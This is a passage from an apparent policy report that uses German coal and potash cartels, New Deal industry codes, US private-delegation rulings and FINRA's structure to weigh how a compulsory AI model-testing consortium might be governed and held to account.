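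Each mine also had one vote in the owners' assembly for every 10,000 tonnes of its quota. A quota of a million tonnes brought a seat on the advisory board, which set the guidelines for prices and quality until 1915. Smaller companies could combine their tonnage to reach a million, which kept the largest from taking too many of the seats. A separate committee fixed the quotas. From 1904 the assembly also set penalties for members that failed to deliver what they had promised, and a levy on members' sales paid for the office. An AI consortium that gave votes in proportion to computing power or revenue would need a similar rule to protect its smaller members.

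From 1896 the syndicate also organised the wholesalers, giving one trading company in each region the exclusive right to sell its coal. That company could sell other producers' coal only with the syndicate's permission, which made it harder for an independent mine to find customers. A voluntary AI body could put similar pressure on a developer that refused to join if cloud providers or large customers agreed to accept only models the body had tested.

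### Why outsiders were a threat

A syndicate keeps prices up by holding back supply. A mine outside it benefits because it can charge nearly the same price without limiting its own sales. In 1893 about a dozen Ruhr mines refused to join the coal syndicate, and its founders did not invite another twelve, which belonged to steel companies.

Those twelve produced about 12% of the district's coal. They sent two thirds of it to their own steelworks and sold the rest, which came to about 4% of Ruhr output. The founders thought this too little to disturb their prices. But the syndicate was soon negotiating with the steel companies, and in 1903 it persuaded them to join with a large concession that exempted the coal each company burned in its own works from both its quota and the levy.

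The exemption hurt the members that owned no steelworks. When demand fell, they had to reduce output and pay for the sales office, while the steel companies' mines could always supply their owners' furnaces. Kroker traces a wave of takeovers to this advantage, as steel companies bought mines and mining companies merged. In 1909 the syndicate tried to cap the exempt coal at the amount that each works had used in 1907, but the cap was too high to change much. The members did not share the levy equally until 1925, and the quarrel continued after that.

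A testing consortium would have to settle a similar question about models that developers use only internally. If the duty to test applied only to models on sale, a developer could keep its strongest model for its own research and avoid the cost of testing it. Developers that sell everything they build would carry most of the burden and would have the same complaint as the Ruhr mines without steelworks.

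Peters (1989) shows in *Managing Competition in German Coal, 1893–1913* that the coal syndicate survived these quarrels for more than twenty years without government support. Its many members had different costs, some cheated, and outsiders competed with it throughout. Peters argues that loopholes in the contract helped keep the syndicate together by giving members room to pursue their own interests.

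Members of the coal syndicate may not have gained much from it. Bittner (2005), in *An event study of the Rhenish-Westphalian Coal Syndicate*, finds moderate gains, mostly for the larger mines, and no effect on company-specific risk, which made up most of a typical mine's risk. *Cartels, managerial incentives, and productive efficiency in German coal mining, 1881-1913* covers up to 28 Ruhr companies and finds that the syndicate made them neither more nor less efficient. These results weaken both the owners' claim that the syndicate rescued their industry and the critics' fear that it made the mines wasteful.

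Peters's finding may not mean that a voluntary AI body could last as well, because the coal owners joined to raise their prices and expected to profit. Developers can't expect such a profit from safety testing, so they have less reason to stay once their competitors have left.

### The Potash Act of 1910

Before the First World War, Germany had a near-monopoly on the world's potash. The mines had sold through a joint office since the late nineteenth century, and the authorities did not object to the cartel. According to *Wachstum erleben*, a history published by the potash company K+S, the Prussian government asked only that German farmers get potash on better terms than foreigners. Prussia also owned potash mines, so it had an interest in the syndicate's profits.

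The potash syndicate's agreement was up for renewal in the summer of 1909. Talks failed on the night of 30 June, and two mines controlled by the Schmidtmann family, Aschersleben and Sollstedt, immediately sold large amounts of potash to American buyers at prices well below the syndicate's. Most of the other owners formed a new syndicate eight days later, but they could not hold their prices while a rival supplied their most important foreign market. The next year the Reichstag, the German parliament, debated these contracts, the mines outside the syndicate and the growing foreign ownership of German mines.

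Germany responded with the Potash Act of 25 May 1910. *Reichsgesetzblatt 1910*, the Werra-Kalibergbau-Museum's catalogue entry on that year's law gazette, describes the result as a compulsory syndicate. The act imposed a quota on every mine and regulated prices. Mines had to pay a heavy charge on sales above their quota, so staying outside the syndicate no longer brought much advantage.

The act also protected pay. *Die deutsche Kaliindustrie* (1929), the report of an official inquiry, explains that the authorities could cut a mine's quota if it broke the rules on average wages. The owner then lost sales as well as the money saved on wages. An AI law could similarly make a developer's access to the market depend on duties that have little to do with the consortium's main task, such as protecting whistleblowers. But each new condition risks giving another group a reason to defend the whole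 arrangement, including the parts that raise prices.

### The American contracts

The charge on excess sales made the American contracts very expensive. Aschersleben and Sollstedt had promised far more potash than their new quotas allowed, and the buyers bore much of the cost. According to the U.S. State Department, Sollstedt's American owners paid the charge under protest from 28 May 1910. The buyers argued that they had signed in good faith before the act existed and that Germany was now taxing away the benefit of their contracts.

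In June the U.S. government asked Germany for urgent relief because the buyers were losing money every day. Germany offered to ask the federal council to extend certain advantages under the act to contracts made before 17 December 1909, but warned that the advantages must have limits (U.S. State Department, 1910). The Lyttelton Times (1910) reported that by the autumn an American commissioner was threatening an extra 25% tariff on German goods.

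The American Attorney General also wanted a grand jury to investigate the mine owners. In a telegram, *The Acting Secretary of State to the American Ambassador*, Adee relayed the Attorney General's view that they had formed an unlawful combination "under cover of the German potash law", had gone far beyond what that law required, and had acted through a company in the United States. The Attorney General asked whether an investigation would disturb the negotiations.

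The German government and the mine owners could not settle the matter with the potash law, because American courts had no duty to accept it as a defence. A compulsory AI consortium could face the same problem abroad. Its members would have a better defence if they did only what the law ordered than if they also used its meetings to reach private agreements.

The two sides signed a settlement in May 1911, as the New Zealand Times' *Potash Dispute Settled* (1911) reported from Berlin. The settlement seems to have been expensive for the Americans. A January 1912 press cable headed *Potash* put the cost of their new contracts at $25 million more than the old ones. The cable does not show how the figure was calculated, and it may be the buyers' own estimate, but it suggests that the act did what the syndicate had failed to do by agreement.

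### A threat in wartime

No such law covered the coal syndicate, whose contract was due to expire in December 1915. The steel companies and the other owners disagreed about quotas, and competition from outsiders had grown. With the country at war, the government could not risk the collapse of the organisation that distributed most Ruhr coal. A decree of 12 July 1915 therefore allowed the authorities to create compulsory coal syndicates if the owners did not form them voluntarily.

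The owners signed a new contract on 14 September. Their renewal committee had taken up the question in 1910, and the records of its talks from May 1914 onwards alone fill nine volumes in the archive that Kroker describes. The decree set a deadline and made failure to agree worse for all the owners, because officials would then have written the terms. It worked much like the penalty in the earlier two-firm example, which changed the firms' behavior without anyone having to pay it.

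This is probably the gentlest way to compel an industry. A legislature could give AI developers a fixed period to form a testing body that met certain conditions, and let an agency impose one if they failed. The conditions would matter a great deal, because AI developers could meet a loose requirement by founding a body that tested very little, whereas the Ruhr owners only had to keep selling coal together, which they already knew how to do.

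### The idea of a common economy

The revolution of November 1918 brought demands to end private ownership of the mines, and miners went on strike in support. Rudolf Wissell, a Social Democrat and trade unionist, became economics minister in February 1919. His under-secretary was Wichard von Moellendorff, an engineer who had helped organise the supply of raw materials during the war. They proposed an alternative they called *Gemeinwirtschaft*, or common economy.

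They meant by this an economy planned and controlled by society for the benefit of the national community. They thought free competition wasted labour and materials that a defeated country could not spare. They wanted private owners, not civil servants, to keep running the factories, while self-governing bodies in each industry decided matters that affected everyone. Employers and workers would have equal weight in these bodies, which would also include traders and consumers. The state would supervise and step in when an industry ignored the common interest.

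Moellendorff and Wissell saw the wartime associations as a foundation for this system. Critics on the left objected that it kept the owners in charge, and business leaders feared a permanent planned economy. The cabinet rejected the wider programme in July 1919, and Wissell resigned. But the national assembly had already passed a Coal Economy Act in March and a Potash Economy Act in April.

### The coal and potash councils

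The coal act required mine owners in each district to join a syndicate. The district syndicates belonged to a national coal association, and the Reich Coal Council, with about 60 members, stood above them. Mine owners and mine workers had equal numbers of seats on the council and together held at least half. Most of the rest went to coal traders, industrial users, cooperatives, household consumers, technical experts and representatives of the German states.

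The council laid down general principles for the industry, and the association set prices within them. The economics minister supervised both. He could object to their decisions and reduce prices he considered harmful to the public.

The council settled some disputes that would otherwise have gone to parliament. In one case, members of the Reichstag proposed changing the syndicates' rules for supplying coal to consumer and other cooperatives. A committee closed the matter after the council adopted its own new principles. Consumer representatives could thus win concessions in the council without a new law.

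The potash council was smaller, with 30 members. According to *Die deutsche Kaliindustrie*, the states chose some of them, and producers, buyers, consumers, workers and salaried staff elected the rest. The Werra-Kalibergbau-Museum's entry on the potash act, *Reichsgesetzblatt 1919*, lists eight seats for workers and five for employers. On those figures, the two groups together would have been three votes short of a majority.

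The council supervised the syndicate, which all producers now had to join. Several smaller offices worked under the council. One checked the mines and their quotas, another checked wages, and each had an appeals body. An agricultural office paid for fertiliser trials and advertising at home, and an arbitration court compensated workers when their mine's quota moved elsewhere. An AI consortium could divide its work in a similar way, so that a developer that failed a test could appeal to people who had not taken part in the first decision.

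In 1919, speakers in the national assembly disagreed over whether trade unions or works councils should choose the worker members (the debates are in the Reichstag records). A works council represents the staff of one company and may want to protect that company's sales. A union covers the whole industry, but its leaders may know less about a particular mine. A consortium that wants workers on its board would face the same choice with AI researchers, who know their own laboratory best but depend on it for their pay.

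### When owners and workers agreed

Moellendorff and Wissell expected the different interests to check each other, but owners and workers often both wanted higher prices. Suppose a tonne of coal sold for 20 marks, of which 12 went to wages. A 10% pay rise would cost the owner 1.20 marks per tonne. If the price rose by 1.50 marks, customers would cover the pay rise and the owner would gain another 30 pfennigs. As long as customers could not buy elsewhere, neither owners nor workers had much reason to object.

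During the inflation after the war, coal prices rose repeatedly to cover higher wages, with the support of both owners and workers. Consumers had too few votes to stop the increases. The minister could veto them, but that protected the public only if the government was willing to use the veto, and its motives were mixed. It feared strikes and taxed coal as a percentage of the price, and Prussia owned mines.

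In an AI consortium, the member companies and their employees might agree just as easily. Both gain if a new model comes out on time, and many AI workers own shares in their employer. Staff could still warn about weak tests, but giving them seats is a poor substitute for giving seats to people a model could harm.

Public members also need to know what the consortium is doing. By the late 1920s, according to one complaint, meetings of the potash syndicate's supervisory board usually lasted half an hour. Members for workers and farmers heard how much potash the syndicate had sold at home, in Europe and overseas, but the board did not discuss prices. These members, according to the complaint, no longer had an overview of the business and so had little influence over what customers paid. Public members of a testing consortium would be in much the same position if they received only a list of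 models that had passed. They would need the full results and staff who could explain them.

### Too many potash mines

The guaranteed quotas also encouraged new mines, which the quotas' supporters had not wanted. An investor who sank a new shaft could claim a quota, and with it a share of sales at a protected price. Germany had roughly 70 potash mines when the 1910 act passed, more than twice as many by the start of the war, and roughly 200 by the early 1920s.

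Demand also grew, but much more slowly. Output of raw potash salts rose 42%, from 8.2 million tonnes in 1910 to 11.6 million in 1913. If all mines had been the same size, each would have had 1.4% of the market with 70 mines, but only 0.5% with 200. Many mines ran far below capacity but still had to pay for their shafts and machinery, which gave their owners a reason to demand higher prices.

Geology made the problem worse. New coal shafts usually had to be deeper and more expensive than earlier ones, but this was less true of potash, and a potash mine needed much less capital than a coal mine. A wartime ban on new shafts had little effect because it exempted shafts that owners had seriously begun before the war. *Die deutsche Kaliindustrie* concludes that the number of mines had grown far beyond what the country needed.

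In October 1921 the government used the compulsory system to undo some of the damage. A new order encouraged owners to close inefficient mines for at least 30 years and banned the sinking of new shafts. Companies could move the quotas of closed mines to their better ones, so they kept their sales without the cost of running the closed mines. Most of the mines were idle by the end of the decade.

A testing consortium would not attract new firms by guaranteeing them a share of the market, but governments may attach other benefits to membership, such as protection from liability. Companies with little to contribute would then have a reason to join, and members who had come to rely on the benefits would resist their removal.

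### The end of the monopoly

The domestic system also depended on Germany's control of the world's potash supply. After the war, Germany had to return Alsace to France, along with the potash mines around Mulhouse. German law could still make every mine in Germany join the syndicate, but German quotas could not bind the Alsatian mines, which were now the most important outside producer and could sell to American farmers.

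The German and French potash industries soon stopped competing and agreed in the mid-1920s to divide their exports, with roughly 70% for Germany and 30% for France. The German syndicate and its member companies made this agreement themselves and only reported it to the potash council, as they did with a large foreign loan. The council's elected representatives therefore had little part in two of the industry's most important decisions of the decade.

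An agent for the German producers told *Time* that the syndicate had kept prices as low as costs allowed and had never restricted production. A critic replied that prices had risen since the latest Franco-German pact, adding nearly $1 million to America's potash bill. The US government took both sales organisations to court under its antitrust laws. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ended the case with a *Final Decree* without hearing evidence on the merits, so the decree does not settle who was right about prices.

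### The law of 1933

Members of the coal syndicate still disagreed, even though membership was compulsory. Their contract came up for renewal in March 1930, and the renewal committee met on 33 days over the next thirteen months. The economics minister had to issue several orders to keep the syndicate going until a new contract took effect in September 1931. Kroker notes that the state intervened more and more often when the syndicate was close to breaking up. Even when the law requires rivals to join an association, someone still has to decide how they share the costs.

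The Nazi government extended this power to every industry with its Compulsory Cartel Act of 15 July 1933, passed a month after the United States adopted a law for its own industry codes. The economics minister could combine firms into a new cartel or force outsiders into an existing one if he thought the industry and the wider economy required it. He could also stop companies from opening new plants or expanding old ones.

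The 1919 law combined compulsory membership with councils where workers and consumers could at least speak. The 1933 act required no such councils, and the government had already destroyed the free trade unions that May. The coal syndicate continued under the new regime until the Allies dissolved it in September 1945. German law still requires most businesses to join a chamber of commerce, but unlike the syndicates, these chambers do not sell their members' goods.

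The change required little new administrative structure, because ministers, owners and officials had spent two decades learning how to run compulsory cartels. A legislature that creates a testing consortium can reduce a similar risk by writing the consortium's narrow purpose and public seats into the statute, so that a minister cannot change them by order. This would not stop a government that controls the legislature, as Germany's did by July 1933.

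## The American industry codes of 1933 and the limits on private rule-making

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the National Industrial Recovery Act on 16 June 1933, a month before Germany's law. The act let each trade write its own rules on pay, hours and competition, and bound every firm in the trade to those rules, including firms that had opposed them. The Supreme Court ended the scheme in less than two years. Its decisions from that period still shape what an American AI consortium could lawfully do, because they limit private delegation, in which a legislature gives rule-making or enforcement power to a private body.

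### How a trade wrote its code

A trade association usually drafted a code and sent it to the National Recovery Administration (NRA), the agency that ran the scheme. Officials held a public hearing, and advisory boards for industry, labour and consumers commented on the draft. The president could then approve the code, with or without changes and conditions, if he found that the association truly represented the trade and admitted members on fair terms, and that the code would not promote monopoly or oppress small firms.

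Once the President had approved a code, a firm that broke it committed an offence and faced a fine of up to $500 for each day the violation lasted. Firms that followed the code were exempt from the antitrust laws. In return, every code had to set minimum pay and maximum hours and recognise the workers' right to bargain collectively. A "code authority", usually drawn from the trade, ran the code from day to day.

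The consumer board could object to a draft but had no vote on it. The NRA approved more than 550 codes in under two years, an average of more than five a week. The board's small staff could not have examined most of them closely, while the trade associations had their own lawyers and cost figures. Many codes restricted price cuts. Public advisers to an AI consortium would face the same imbalance if developers sent them frequent changes to technical tests.

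### Output and compliance

In *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian (2004) modelled an economy in which firms could collude on prices only if they also paid high wages. In the model, higher prices reduced sales and higher wages discouraged hiring. They attributed about 60% of the gap between actual output and its long-run trend to these policies. Owners and workers on Germany's coal council had made a similar bargain.

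Cole and Ohanian's estimate extends past the codes to the end of the 1930s because they argue that the government went on tolerating collusion and supporting high wages after the codes ended. Gauti Eggertsson (2012) reached the opposite conclusion in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?* He argued that when prices are falling and interest rates are near zero, a policy that makes people expect higher prices encourages them to spend sooner. The dispute concerns price and wage fixing, so it has little bearing on a consortium that only tests models.

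Many firms soon ignored their industry codes. Barbara Alexander (1997), in *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries under the National Recovery Administration*, traced much of this failure to differences in firms' costs. Suppose one firm can make a product for $8 and another for $10, and their code sets a minimum price of $11. The lower-cost firm could charge $9.50, take its rival's customers and still earn $1.50 on each sale. The other firm would lose 50 cents per sale at that price, so it needs its rival to follow the code.

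A rule can also cost some AI developers much more than others, depending for example on whether they publish their model weights. But cheating would be easier to detect among a dozen developers than among the huge numbers of shops and small factories the NRA had to watch. The developers could still disagree bitterly about what the rules should be.

### The poultry and coal cases

The Schechter brothers ran kosher slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. Prosecutors charged them with breaking the code for New York's live poultry trade, partly by letting customers choose individual birds and by selling an unfit chicken. In May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned their convictions in *Schechter Poultry*. It held that Congress's power over interstate trade did not cover their local sales, and that Congress had given the president almost no standard for deciding which codes to approve.

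The government had pointed out that businesspeople knew their own trades, but Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes replied that this did not allow Congress to let trade associations make law. The president's signature didn't make the codes constitutional, because the act let him turn almost any private proposal into law.

A year later, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Court struck down a law that let producers of more than two thirds of the nation's coal and representatives of more than half its miners agree on maximum hours binding on the whole industry. The Court considered this worse than giving the power to officials, because the majority could use it against competing mines. Requiring the workers' agreement did not protect the producers in the minority.

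Congress tried again in 1937. Under the new coal law, district boards made up mostly of producers proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* in 1940 because the commission set the prices and the boards only assisted it. *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026) draws the modern test from these cases in a ruling for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A private body may exercise government power only if it "functions subordinately" to an agency that supervises it and can approve, reject or change what it does.

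### The last word on horseracing rules

Duncan applied the test to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit corporation. Under a 2020 law, the Authority writes and enforces national rules on doping, medication and track safety for thoroughbred racing. It sends each draft rule to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which publishes it for comment and has 60 days to approve or reject it. No rule takes effect without the FTC's approval, but under the original law the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute and with rules already in force.

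This left the FTC with little control. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit struck down the rule-making scheme in November 2022, and Congress quickly amended the law so that the FTC could "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The Fifth Circuit now accepts the scheme because the FTC can replace a rule simply for disagreeing with its policy. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits also accept it, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

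The horse owners objected that a bad rule could still bind them until the FTC changed it. Duncan answered that the FTC could postpone a rule's starting date, and that a court could deal with the problem if a bad rule did take effect before the FTC changed it. The same problem could arise under Thomas's plan for AI, described earlier, in which benchmark updates would take effect at once. A developer might miss a launch because of a faulty benchmark that the agency suspended only a month later.

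The Supreme Court returned to private delegation in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service with mandatory contributions from telecom companies. *Article I Leading Case*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a private administrator estimates the fund's expenses and adds up the companies' expected revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to calculate the contributions.

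The Court upheld the arrangement. The FCC appointed the administrator's board, approved its budget and could revise its projections before they took effect. The administrator made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". Legis1, a legislative news service, reads the decision to mean that an agency's approval is enough, however freely the agency gives it. That reading may go too far for AI, because deciding how much help a model may give to someone building a weapon is a policy judgment. A court could reasonably expect an agency to examine such a rule more closely than a forecast of phone subsidies.

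### Penalties before review

The appeals courts disagree about enforcement. By June 2026 the Authority had listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. In one case, its investigators searched a veterinarian's trailer and found two buckets of a substance that the Authority had banned two weeks earlier. He had bought it long before the ban and forgotten it was there. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

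The FTC can review a penalty afresh, but the law gives it no role in deciding whether to investigate, search, demand records or charge someone. Penalties apply immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends them. The Authority can also ask a court to order someone to stop breaking its rules without consulting the FTC. Duncan compares this to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the police review the fines afterwards. The Fifth Circuit held the enforcement provisions unconstitutional because the FTC's review comes only after the Authority has already enforced the law.

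The Sixth Circuit upheld the same provisions in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC can reverse any penalty and use its rule-making power to restrain the Authority's investigators, for instance by banning excessive demands for records. Duncan replies that an agency can't rewrite a division of powers that Congress put in the statute.

The FTC has already used its own rules to tighten its control. Its oversight rule requires it to approve the Authority's budget, and it approved the 2026 budget by two votes to none, although the Fifth Circuit had accepted Texas's claim that the FTC does not approve the budget. This gives the FTC some influence over how the Authority uses its investigators, which helps the Sixth Circuit's argument a little. But it does not give the FTC a say in whether the Authority searches a particular barn or takes a particular trainer to court, and on those powers the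 Fifth Circuit has the better reading of the statute.

FINRA, the stockbrokers' compulsory association, wanted to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviewed it, and the firm might have closed in the meantime. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had passed. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other powers in place.

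The SEC also has stronger powers over FINRA than the FTC has over the horseracing body. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, remove FINRA's directors for cause and end FINRA's regulatory role. The Fifth Circuit relied on these differences but expressly left open whether FINRA's position is constitutional.

The Supreme Court may have to settle the disagreement. In June 2025 it sent all three horseracing cases back to the appeals courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, according to the Authority (HISA, 2025). Oklahoma and its allies asked the Court in May 2026 to review the Sixth Circuit's decision (Supreme Court docket, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al.*, 2026). The federal government's reply was due on 28 August.

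A Texas racetrack, Gulf Coast Racing, filed another petition after the Fifth Circuit's ruling. The petition was still pending in mid-September, when Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks petitions, put its chance of a hearing at 28%, compared with about 4% for a typical case of its kind. The Fifth Circuit has suspended its judgment, so the Authority can continue enforcing its rules in Texas and Mississippi. FBT Gibbons notes that litigation has stopped enforcement in Louisiana and West Virginia.

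### Who may sit on the board

Gulf Coast's petition concerns how the Authority's directors are appointed. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, with Senate approval for the most senior, but the Authority chooses its own directors. The Fifth Circuit accepted this on the grounds that the Authority is private, since its founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the law and the government appoints none of its board.

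The libertarian Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* objects that this makes the constitutional rule easy to avoid. It argues that directors who can issue binding federal rules are federal officers, whatever their organisation is called. If the Supreme Court agreed, Congress could not give comparable powers to the Frontier Model Forum or SAFA without changing their boards.

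Whether a consortium is public or private affects who can choose its public representatives. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, an AI consortium would probably count as part of the government if Congress created it and gave the president permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Trade unions and consumer groups could then suggest, but not appoint, directors with significant powers. In a private consortium, they could fill some seats themselves, as workers and consumers did on the German potash council, but a federal agency would need firm control over the consortium's decisions.

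Since *Carter Coal*, regulated firms have also been able to argue that a law denies them due process if it lets self-interested competitors regulate them. The horse owners lost this argument partly because the 2020 law bars people with a financial interest in the horses from the Authority's board. Thomas's plan would lack that protection because it would give each AI developer a seat. The plan's supporters would have to rely on the supervising agency's control, as the government did in *Adkins*.

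### Two imagined AI consortia

Suppose Congress required frontier developers to join a consortium that wrote binding rules for testing. In one version, each new rule would take effect after 60 days unless the Commerce Department objected. In the other, no rule would take effect until the department approved it. Requiring approval would not guarantee that the second version survived in court, because the original horseracing law also required it and the Fifth Circuit still struck that law down. The department's grounds for intervening matter at least as much as whether rules need its approval.

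| | The department can reject or change a rule for any policy reason | The department can only check that a rule fits the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Rules take effect unless the department objects | Probably lawful, but easier to challenge | Probably unlawful |
| Rules need the department's approval | Lawful under the current appeals court rulings | Unlawful under the Fifth Circuit's 2022 ruling |

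The first consortium could point to the FCC's procedure in *Consumers' Research*, under which the administrator's figures counted as approved if the FCC did nothing for 14 days. But those figures came from a calculation, while a testing rule involves judgments about acceptable danger. An understaffed department might let dozens of these rules through without reading them. Congress could strengthen this version by letting the department extend the 60 days, suspend a rule at any time and write a replacement. Congress would also need to state what the rules are for, such as reducing the risk of biological and cyber attacks, to avoid the fault the Court found in the 1933 act.

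The second consortium has a stronger legal basis but could be slower, and models may outgrow a test while the department is still considering an update. A deadline for the decision would help, provided that the proposal lapsed if the department missed the deadline. If the department's silence counted as approval, the second consortium would work much like the first.

Neither version settles who can stop a model's release. Suppose a model fails a test for biological risk the day before its launch. If the consortium itself ordered a halt and fined the developer, the Fifth Circuit would probably find the same fault it found in the horseracing law. If membership was required to do business and the consortium expelled the developer immediately, the Alpine ruling would be a serious obstacle. It would be legally safer for the consortium to send the result to the Commerce Department, whose officials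 would decide whether to block the model. They could act quickly in an emergency, as the overnight order that froze Anthropic's models showed.

Access to the model raises a similar problem. The Fifth Circuit treats searches and compulsory demands for records as government powers, so a consortium might need the department's approval each time it forced a member to open its systems. Congress could instead let the department demand access and have the consortium's testers inspect the systems on its behalf. Members would still share the testing, but a developer that refused access would be defying the government rather than its competitors.

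## FINRA: compulsory membership for American stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) grew out of one of the industry codes that the Supreme Court ended in 1935. It is a non-profit body that oversees about 3,200 stockbroking firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them. Most firms that trade securities for the American public must belong to it, and they pay most of its costs.

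FINRA is the model for Hassabis's AI standards body and Thomas's plan for compulsory membership. It pays market salaries from its members' fees and can change a rule faster than Congress can change a law. Rival firms can also use it to agree on standards of conduct without breaking antitrust law.

### From an industry code to compulsory membership

Investment bankers founded a trade group in 1912, but it could not enforce its standards, and many members did not want it to. A code the bankers drafted in late 1933 gave those standards legal force for about 18 months. According to the SEC Historical Society, administration officials asked the SEC to enforce the code after the Supreme Court's ruling. The SEC preferred a separate association under its own supervision, and it worked with the bankers on a bill.

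The Maloney Act of June 1938 let an association of brokers register with the SEC if its rules met certain conditions. The association had to admit qualified brokers, represent its members fairly, and give an accused member specific charges and a chance to answer them (U.S. Congress, 1938). Its rules could not fix prices, commissions or minimum profits. An AI law could copy that ban almost word for word. The act reserved no board seats for the public, and Congress did not require that any director represent investors until 1975.

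Joining was voluntary, but staying out was expensive because the association could make its members deal with outside firms on the same terms as the public. If a member sold a new bond to the public at $100 and to fellow dealers at $98, another member could buy it at $98, resell it at $100 and keep $2. An outsider would have to pay $100 and would earn nothing by reselling at that price.

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year. Congress had expected several associations, perhaps one for each region, but no other general association appeared.

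From 1964 the SEC directly supervised brokers that had not joined an association, which meant running a second system for a minority of firms. Congress ended this arrangement in 1983 by requiring almost every registered broker to join one. Brokers that trade only on an exchange to which they belong can still be exempt, but the SEC has narrowed the exemption (Astarita, *SEC Adopts Amendments to Exemption From National Securities Association Membership*). In July 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms to form FINRA (SEC notice, 2009).

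Congress could make membership compulsory for AI developers in similar steps. Government departments could first buy only from members of a testing body. A developer that distrusted its rivals could have a government agency test its models instead, as brokers outside the industry association once chose SEC oversight. That choice would protect newcomers from a hostile association, but the government would have to pay for a second set of testers.

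### One rule, from draft to force

Under the 1938 act, a new rule took effect 30 days after the association filed it, unless the SEC disapproved. The SEC could cancel any rule, but it could make its own changes only on a few subjects, such as discipline and the choice of directors. Congress gave the SEC more power in *Public Law 94-29* (1975). The SEC must now approve most rules before they take effect, and it can add to or delete from any rule on its own initiative.

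FINRA's Rule 4111 is an example of this process. It deals with firms that employ many brokers with records of misconduct. Some of these firms had closed without paying customers the compensation they owed. FINRA published a draft for comment in May 2019 and filed the rule in November 2020 with the SEC, which published it for a second round of comments. FINRA amended the text, the SEC approved it in July 2021, and it took effect in January 2022. Each year, FINRA now compares every firm's record with those of firms of similar size. It can require the worst ones to set aside money that they cannot withdraw without its consent.

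The whole process took 32 months, during which an AI test could easily go out of date. FINRA spent 18 of those months working on the rule before filing it.

Minor changes follow a faster route. They take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and Thomas notes that the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Fee changes can also take this route. FINRA's board approved a set of fee increases in March 2024, according to FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026), and then filed them with the SEC. The SEC publishes such filings for comment, and a wrong fee is easy to refund. A benchmark update under Thomas's plan would be harder to undo if it loosened a test and developers released models before the agency had read the change.

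### One case, from complaint to court

In 2006 John Saad, a regional director at a brokerage in Atlanta, claimed expenses for a business trip he had not taken and for a phone he had bought for someone else. His employer fired him. FINRA's enforcement staff filed a complaint in 2007, and a hearing panel barred him from working for any member firm. He appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, FINRA's internal appeals body, whose members come from inside and outside the industry. The council upheld the bar.

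Saad then went to the SEC, which upheld the bar in 2010. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back in 2013 because the SEC had not considered facts in his favour, including that his employer had already punished him. The SEC upheld the bar again, and the court returned part of the case a second time in 2017. The court accepted the bar in 2020, 13 years after the complaint.

The 1938 act automatically suspended a penalty while the SEC reviewed it. Congress removed that protection in 1975. FINRA's own rules still suspend most penalties during an SEC review, but not bars or expulsions, so Alpine Securities faced closure before the SEC had reviewed its case. The old rule would be too generous for AI if it let a developer keep selling a dangerous model throughout an appeal. A law could suspend fines during a review but keep an agency's order to block a model in force.

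### Who sits on the board

FINRA's board has 22 seats.

| Governors | Seats | Who fills the seats |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 11 | The board, from candidates its nominating committee proposes |
| Industry, elected | 7 | Member firms, voting in three groups by size |
| Industry, appointed | 3 | The board, from candidates its nominating committee proposes |
| Chief executive | 1 | Holds the seat by virtue of the job |

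Public governors therefore have half the votes, and the industry holds most of the rest. The board itself appoints the public governors. Its chair, Scott Curtis, is an industry governor and the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James. Member firms re-elected him to the board in July 2026 (FINRA, 2026).

A public governor may have no material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory body, apart from serving as a public director of one. But under FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation*, a person stops counting as an industry governor a year after leaving a brokerage. The current public governors include a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler and two former heads of the SEC's trading division. Another is the general counsel of the Texas teachers' pension fund, which invests for ordinary savers.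 The board's published list includes nobody from an organisation of small investors.

Lawyers who represent investors have long complained about this. The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, the investor lawyers' bar association, argued that the structure gave the industry substantial control over FINRA, at a time when the board had 13 public governors. Financial Advisor reported a FINRA spokeswoman's reply that every governor must act without bias for the good of investors, the industry and the market. Her reply described the governors' duty but didn't address the complaint about who gets appointed. Under the same one-year rule, an executive who left an AI developer could count as a member of the public a year later.

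The elections give each large firm more weight than each small one. Large firms (at least 500 registered staff) elect three governors, and small firms (up to 150) also elect three. In April 2026 there were 156 large firms and 2,847 small ones, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), so a large firm's vote counted for about 18 times as much as a small firm's. Large firms employ far more brokers, which partly justifies the difference. A small firm's candidate can get on the ballot without the nominating committee's support by collecting signatures from 3% of small firms, or 86 firms in 2026.

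### Budget and staff

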